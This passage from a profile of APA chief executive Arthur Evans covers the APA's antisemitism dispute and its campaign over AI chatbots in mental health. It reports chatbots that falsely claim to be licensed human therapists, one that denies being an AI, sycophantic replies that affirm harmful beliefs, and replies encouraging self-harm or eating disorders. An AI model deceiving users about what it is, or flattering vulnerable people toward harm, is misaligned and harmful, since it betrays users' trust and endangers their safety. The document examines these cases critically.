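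A second argument is over the Association of Jewish Psychologists' application to become one of the ethnic psychological associations that the APA recognizes. Opponents said that Jews benefit from "white privilege" and do not face the same structural oppression as other minorities. In August 2026 the APA postponed the vote for the second time that year. The ADL called this a double standard in a press release that San Diego Jewish World published as *ADL critical of the American Psychological Association’s treatment of Jewish members* (2026).

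The APA rejects the House report's conclusions. Its president, Wendi Williams, said the association "unequivocally condemns antisemitism in all its forms" and had taken "meaningful steps" so that Jewish members could take part fully and safely (Dolan, 2026, *House Republicans accuse the American Psychological Association of tolerating antisemitism*).

Evans has been less visible in the dispute than the elected presidents. The committee addressed its opening letter to Debra Kawahara, the president in 2025, and Williams gave the public reply. Other people wrote the emails that drew the most attention. Evans's responsibility varies by charge. He had no power to stop the Council from adopting its resolution or delaying its vote, and de las Fuentes held an elected office. But the chief diversity officer and the people who turned down the ADL's survey belonged to the staff he runs. As chief executive,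 he is responsible for how APA employees handle members' complaints, whether or not he knew about these particular messages.

Federal scrutiny could have serious consequences for the APA. Lapin (2026) reported in *Feds investigating antisemitism allegations at American Psychological Association* that the US Department of Health and Human Services began examining in June 2026 whether the association had encouraged antisemitic practices. In September an advisory committee to the Department of Education recommended suspending federal recognition of the APA's accreditation commission for a year. The commission accredits more than 1,300 training programs, and many licensing boards and employers look for graduates of such programs.

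### Membership in 2026

Evans appears to have kept his post through all this. An undated biography from Trust for America's Health, a public health policy organization, describes him as the APA's chief executive.

On paper, the membership decline Evans inherited has reversed. The APA had about 115,700 members when he started in 2017 and reported 146,000 in 2023. EBRI's more recent biography puts the total at over 173,000, and by November 2026 the association was claiming more than 190,000, according to Edelson, a rise of about 64 percent since 2017. The description of who counts as a member has not changed. PCC and EBRI both list researchers, educators, clinicians, consultants and students, but neither gives the size of each group. The total can also include "life status" members, who pay no dues. The APA clearly has more members than in 2017, but it is much less clear how many of the newcomers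 are working psychologists and how many are the researchers Evans hoped to win back.

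## How AI chatbots became an APA concern

In 2023 Evans was writing about tools built for health care, and he saw therapy chatbots mainly as a way to reach people who could not get care. Fifteen months later he told federal regulators that some chatbots could lead vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. By 2025 he was worried about entertainment apps on which anyone could create a "psychologist".

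### The 2023 Senate testimony

In the fall of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of AI Insight Forums to help senators decide how to regulate AI. In *Written Testimony of Arthur C. Evans Jr., PhD*, dated November 8, Evans (2023) included "therapeutic chatbots" among the AI tools that already showed promise. He thought AI could catch problems early and bring treatment to far more people, much as he had tried to do in Philadelphia with the population health approach. He also asked the federal agencies that approve medical products and run Medicare and Medicaid to work out how to regulate and pay for these tools, because he wrote that they would never be widely used otherwise.

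He attached conditions to his support, asking for rigorous testing and for companies to tell users what data they collect, who can see it and what happens to it. He thought outside researchers should have access to anonymized data, and he warned that biased training data could widen gaps in care. He also thought that developers should not simply give teenagers tools made for adults, and that teenagers should have some training before they use AI.

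Much of the testimony was about work and education. In a survey by the APA and the Harris Poll, 46 percent of workers worried that AI would make some or all of their duties obsolete. Of the workers who worried about AI, 51 percent said their job harmed their mental health, compared with 29 percent of those who did not worry about it. Evans used these figures to argue for helping the workers most at risk. The figures do not show that AI caused the distress, since people who are unhappy at work may also worry more about losing their jobs.

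Evans complained that people often don't know when they are dealing with AI, but he did not discuss chatbots that pose as licensed clinicians. His complaint later became central to his case.

### Two lawsuits and a letter

Early therapy chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa followed rules and scripts written by mental health professionals, often exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. Generative chatbots such as ChatGPT compose their own replies, so nobody can vet them all in advance. Character.AI, a generative app made for entertainment, lets users create characters for others to talk to. Many users created therapists, and these characters often claimed degrees from specific universities, according to a New York Times report carried by The Salt Lake Tribune.

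In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida, along with Google, which had funded the company. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14 after months of using companion chatbots. She says one of the characters he talked to falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999.

In December the parents of J.F., a 17-year-old with autism, sued Character.AI in Texas. They say he became hostile and violent toward them when they tried to limit his screen time. According to their complaint, he asked a psychologist character about the conflict, and it replied that his childhood had been "robbed" from him and asked whether he felt it was too late to get it back. The parents also argued that such characters break the laws against practicing without a license.

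Evans wrote that month to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair or deceptive business practices, asking it to investigate Character.AI and similar companies. He argued that chatbots posing as human, licensed professionals "fit squarely within the mission of the FTC". In *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*, Dupré quotes the letter from Mashable's reporting. An investigation could force the companies to hand over internal data and lead to legal action.

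Going to the FTC affected what the APA had to prove, because the FTC can act against a claim that is likely to mislead consumers without first showing that the claim injured anyone. The agency does not license psychologists or judge whether a treatment works. In February 2025, the month Evans presented his concerns to an FTC panel, the agency penalized a company called DoNotPay for advertising "the world's first robot lawyer". The case looks like a useful precedent, but DoNotPay wrote its own advertising, while Character.AI's users wrote the therapist characters, so the FTC would probably have had to show that Character.AI was responsible for them.

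### Evans's argument and the evidence for it

Evans told the panel, in effect, that chatbots claim professional credentials, users trust them, and the chatbots then affirm beliefs that a clinician would challenge. If the user is vulnerable, someone may get hurt. The evidence that chatbots claim these credentials is much stronger than the evidence that this leads to harm.

It is easy to confirm without relying on the lawsuits that chatbots claim credentials. When Dupré tried one of Character.AI's popular therapist characters, it claimed to be a licensed human therapist with a Harvard degree. Its profile showed more than a million chats.

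It is less clear how many users believe such claims. Evans argued that ten years earlier it would have been obvious that users were not talking to a person. Some experimental evidence suggests that chatbots can now sound like good therapists. S. Gabe Hatch, a clinical psychologist and AI entrepreneur, had 830 people compare how ChatGPT and human clinicians replied to written accounts of fictional couples in therapy. They rated the chatbot's replies higher overall and often called them more "empathic". But reading short passages about other people's problems is very different from depending on a chatbot for help.

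People may also trust chatbots without being deceived about what they are. Daniel Oberhaus, who has written a book on AI in psychiatry, thinks people open up to chatbots partly because they know no person is judging them. If he is right, requiring every chatbot to disclose that it is software would end the false claims, but much of the trust would remain.

Evans's main professional objection was to how the chatbots respond. A good therapist is supportive but will also question a patient's belief that everyone is against them. Generative chatbots tend to agree with the user, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Evans called their methods "antithetical to what a trained clinician would do" and said that a human therapist who gave the same answers could lose a license or face legal liability. His clearest example, the reply to J.F., comes from a court filing. Researchers who studied conversations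 posted on Reddit also found screenshots of chatbots encouraging self-harm and eating disorders. People post the conversations that shock them, so the screenshots show that such replies occur but are weak evidence of how often.

Some researchers have since described how the harm might build up. The chatbot agrees with a mistaken belief, the user becomes surer of it and returns with a stronger version, and the chatbot agrees again. The user also grows more attached to the chatbot and sees less of other people who might object. Computer simulations show that this loop could happen, but they cannot show how many real users it affects.

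The claim that chatbots caused serious harm is the hardest to establish, and in early 2025 Evans was relying mostly on the two lawsuits. Both families describe real and terrible events, but their accounts of the cause were allegations. Setzer had used companion chatbots for months, and the supposed therapist was only one of the characters he talked to. J.F. was already in conflict with his parents over screen time. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, later reported on a paper that links extensive chatbot use to severe outcomes, including suicide. But people in distress may also use chatbots more, so this link doesn't show how much of the harm the chatbots caused.

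This was probably enough to justify asking for an investigation. Anyone could see the false credentials, and the companies held the records that could show what happened next.

### Character.AI's reply and the case for chatbots

Character.AI responded that people use the app to write stories and role-play. It told the Times that every chat included a notice saying that characters are not real people and that their statements should be treated as fiction. Characters with names such as "psychologist" or "doctor" carried an additional warning not to rely on them for professional advice, and a pop-up directed users to a help line if they mentioned suicide or self-harm. The company was also planning parental controls. It said more than 80 percent of its users were adults, but a large number could still have been children.

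Meetali Jain, a lawyer in both cases, replied that a disclaimer does little when the conversation suggests the opposite. Dupré's test supports her, since the character denied being an AI on a page that labeled it as one. If a company can detect "therapist" in a character's name and add a warning, it could presumably also stop that character from claiming a license.

A better defense of therapy chatbots in general starts with the shortage of care that Evans had described to the Senate. Hatch said he could see at most 40 people a week in one-hour sessions. He wanted humans to keep supervising the chatbots, but he feared that regulation would hold back tools that could reach many more people. He has a commercial interest in this, though the shortage is real. The APA never opposed chatbots outright. Vaile Wright, its senior director of health care innovation, said the task was to get people "the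 right products that are actually going to help them".

A trial published in March 2025 suggests that such products are possible. Researchers at Dartmouth built a generative chatbot for therapy, called Therabot, and tested it on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used it for four weeks while the others waited. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51 percent on average, a significantly larger improvement than in the waiting group. This is encouraging, but a waiting list is a weak comparison, and staff monitored the conversations so that they could step in. The result is also poor evidence about how a character that a stranger wrote for entertainment would affect users. Chatbots made for health purposes can be unsafe too. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association suspended its own chatbot, Tessa, after it gave users weight loss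 tips.

Contributors to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* compare AI with both ordinary talk therapy and no treatment. A mediocre chatbot could be a poor substitute for a therapist but still help someone who doesn't have one, provided it does not make a crisis worse. The report's introduction names only one point on which all the contributors agree, that the field urgently needs more research.

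### The 2025 advisories, the FTC and the courts

During 2025 the APA widened its concern from fake therapists to ordinary chatbots. In June it issued a health advisory on AI and adolescents. In November it issued a second, the *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), which covers general-purpose chatbots and wellness applications (consumer apps for mood or stress that do not claim to treat a disorder). The advisory warns people not to use either as a substitute for a qualified professional.

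The November advisory attributes the demand for chatbots partly to failures in health care. There are too few providers, especially in rural areas, and the insurance system discourages many from accepting insurance. Evans had spent two decades working on similar problems in government. These failures also make the advisory's advice harder to follow, because a person who turned to a chatbot for lack of a therapist gains little from hearing that a therapist would be better.

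The wider scope matters because an argument about deception does not apply to most of this use. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a divorce usually knows that it is not a psychologist, and nobody has claimed that it is. The concern in such cases is whether the chatbot responds well, which calls for safety testing.

Mitch Prinstein, who then worked for the APA, testified about the issue in the Senate that September. He said that more than half of young people were using chatbots at least a few times a month, and that lawmakers did not need to wait for long-term studies before acting (Prinstein, 2025). When Senator Chris Coons asked afterwards about independent research, Prinstein supported a bill to give outside researchers a way to study social media platforms, and called such legislation "essential" (*"Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots" Questions for the Record*, Prinstein, 2025). Evans had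 made a similar request about AI two years earlier.

The FTC opened an inquiry the same month, ordering seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Evans had requested a similar inquiry nine months earlier, but the lawsuits and news coverage had also drawn attention to these companies, so the timing does not show that his letter prompted the FTC to act. The orders sought information and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

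In the Florida case, a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go forward in May 2025 and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 that November. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with several families, including those in Florida and Texas. Because these cases would not go to trial, no jury would decide whether the chatbots had caused the harm.

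### The APA's AI center and its supporters

By then the APA was also working with AI companies. It has a unit, APA Labs, for projects that combine psychology and technology, and it has set up a Center for Behavioral Science and AI. A banner on its website lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as the center's "Founding Supporters" but gives no amounts or conditions for their support.

All four companies make chatbots of the kind the November advisory covers. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, a discussion that included an APA expert, listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot as familiar examples, one from each supporter. Google was also a defendant in the Florida lawsuit that had helped prompt Evans's letter. The center therefore needs firm rules on who chooses the studies and whether a supporter can delay or stop an unwelcome result, although none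 of this shows that the companies influence its work.

The APA also has a separate project with OpenAI, one of the four. *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 6, describes plans for guides for parents and materials to help clinicians and school psychologists recognize overreliance on AI. The two organizations had held a meeting earlier in the year with researchers, educators and young people. Evans said the work was about "making sure that knowledge reaches the people building these systems".

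This fits his 2023 advice to psychologists to take their research to influential people in technology. But the OpenAI announcement doesn't mention money or the APA's right to publish findings the company dislikes. It also doesn't promise outside researchers any data, although Evans had asked for that in his testimony. The most concrete plans are for parents and clinicians, while the work "can help inform" changes to the product over time. Families may well need the guides, but they might end up managing problems that OpenAI could fix in the product's design.

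Zak Stein founded the AI Psychological Research Coalition with support from the Center for Humane Technology, the Human Change Foundation, the University of North Carolina and Prinstein, a professor there. The name still included the word "Harms" when Fairplay (2026), a group that campaigns against marketing to children, joined the coalition's launch in February. The coalition held its first conference in Chapel Hill on October 19 and 20, according to its *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). Lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended along with psychologists, Chatterjee (2026) reported for NPR in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*.

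The APA sent representatives too. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), the organizers had expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities, and participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research, including acute mental illness, dependency and child development. Prinstein described a survey of more than 2,000 middle schoolers, over half of whom already used chatbots. Roughly two to four children in each classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child.

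The coalition has its own commitments, and describes itself in its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". Garcia was one of the speakers, and the law center that filed the Texas suit also sent people. The coalition's partners would find it awkward if research showed that chatbots do little harm, just as the APA center's supporters would if it showed that they do a lot. Readers of either group's studies will want to know whether the researchers fixed their methods in advance and published whatever they found.

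### Large-scale AI risks

The largest dangers Evans raised in his testimony were job losses, discrimination and invasions of privacy. He asked for AI to be "human-centric", by which he meant that people should stay involved in developing, deploying and evaluating it. His reported remarks to the FTC and his statement on the OpenAI project are about how chatbots treat their users. He did not mention loss of control, the possibility that people could become unable to direct or stop powerful AI systems, in his testimony, and he did not take a position on it or other catastrophic risks from AI in any of these sources.
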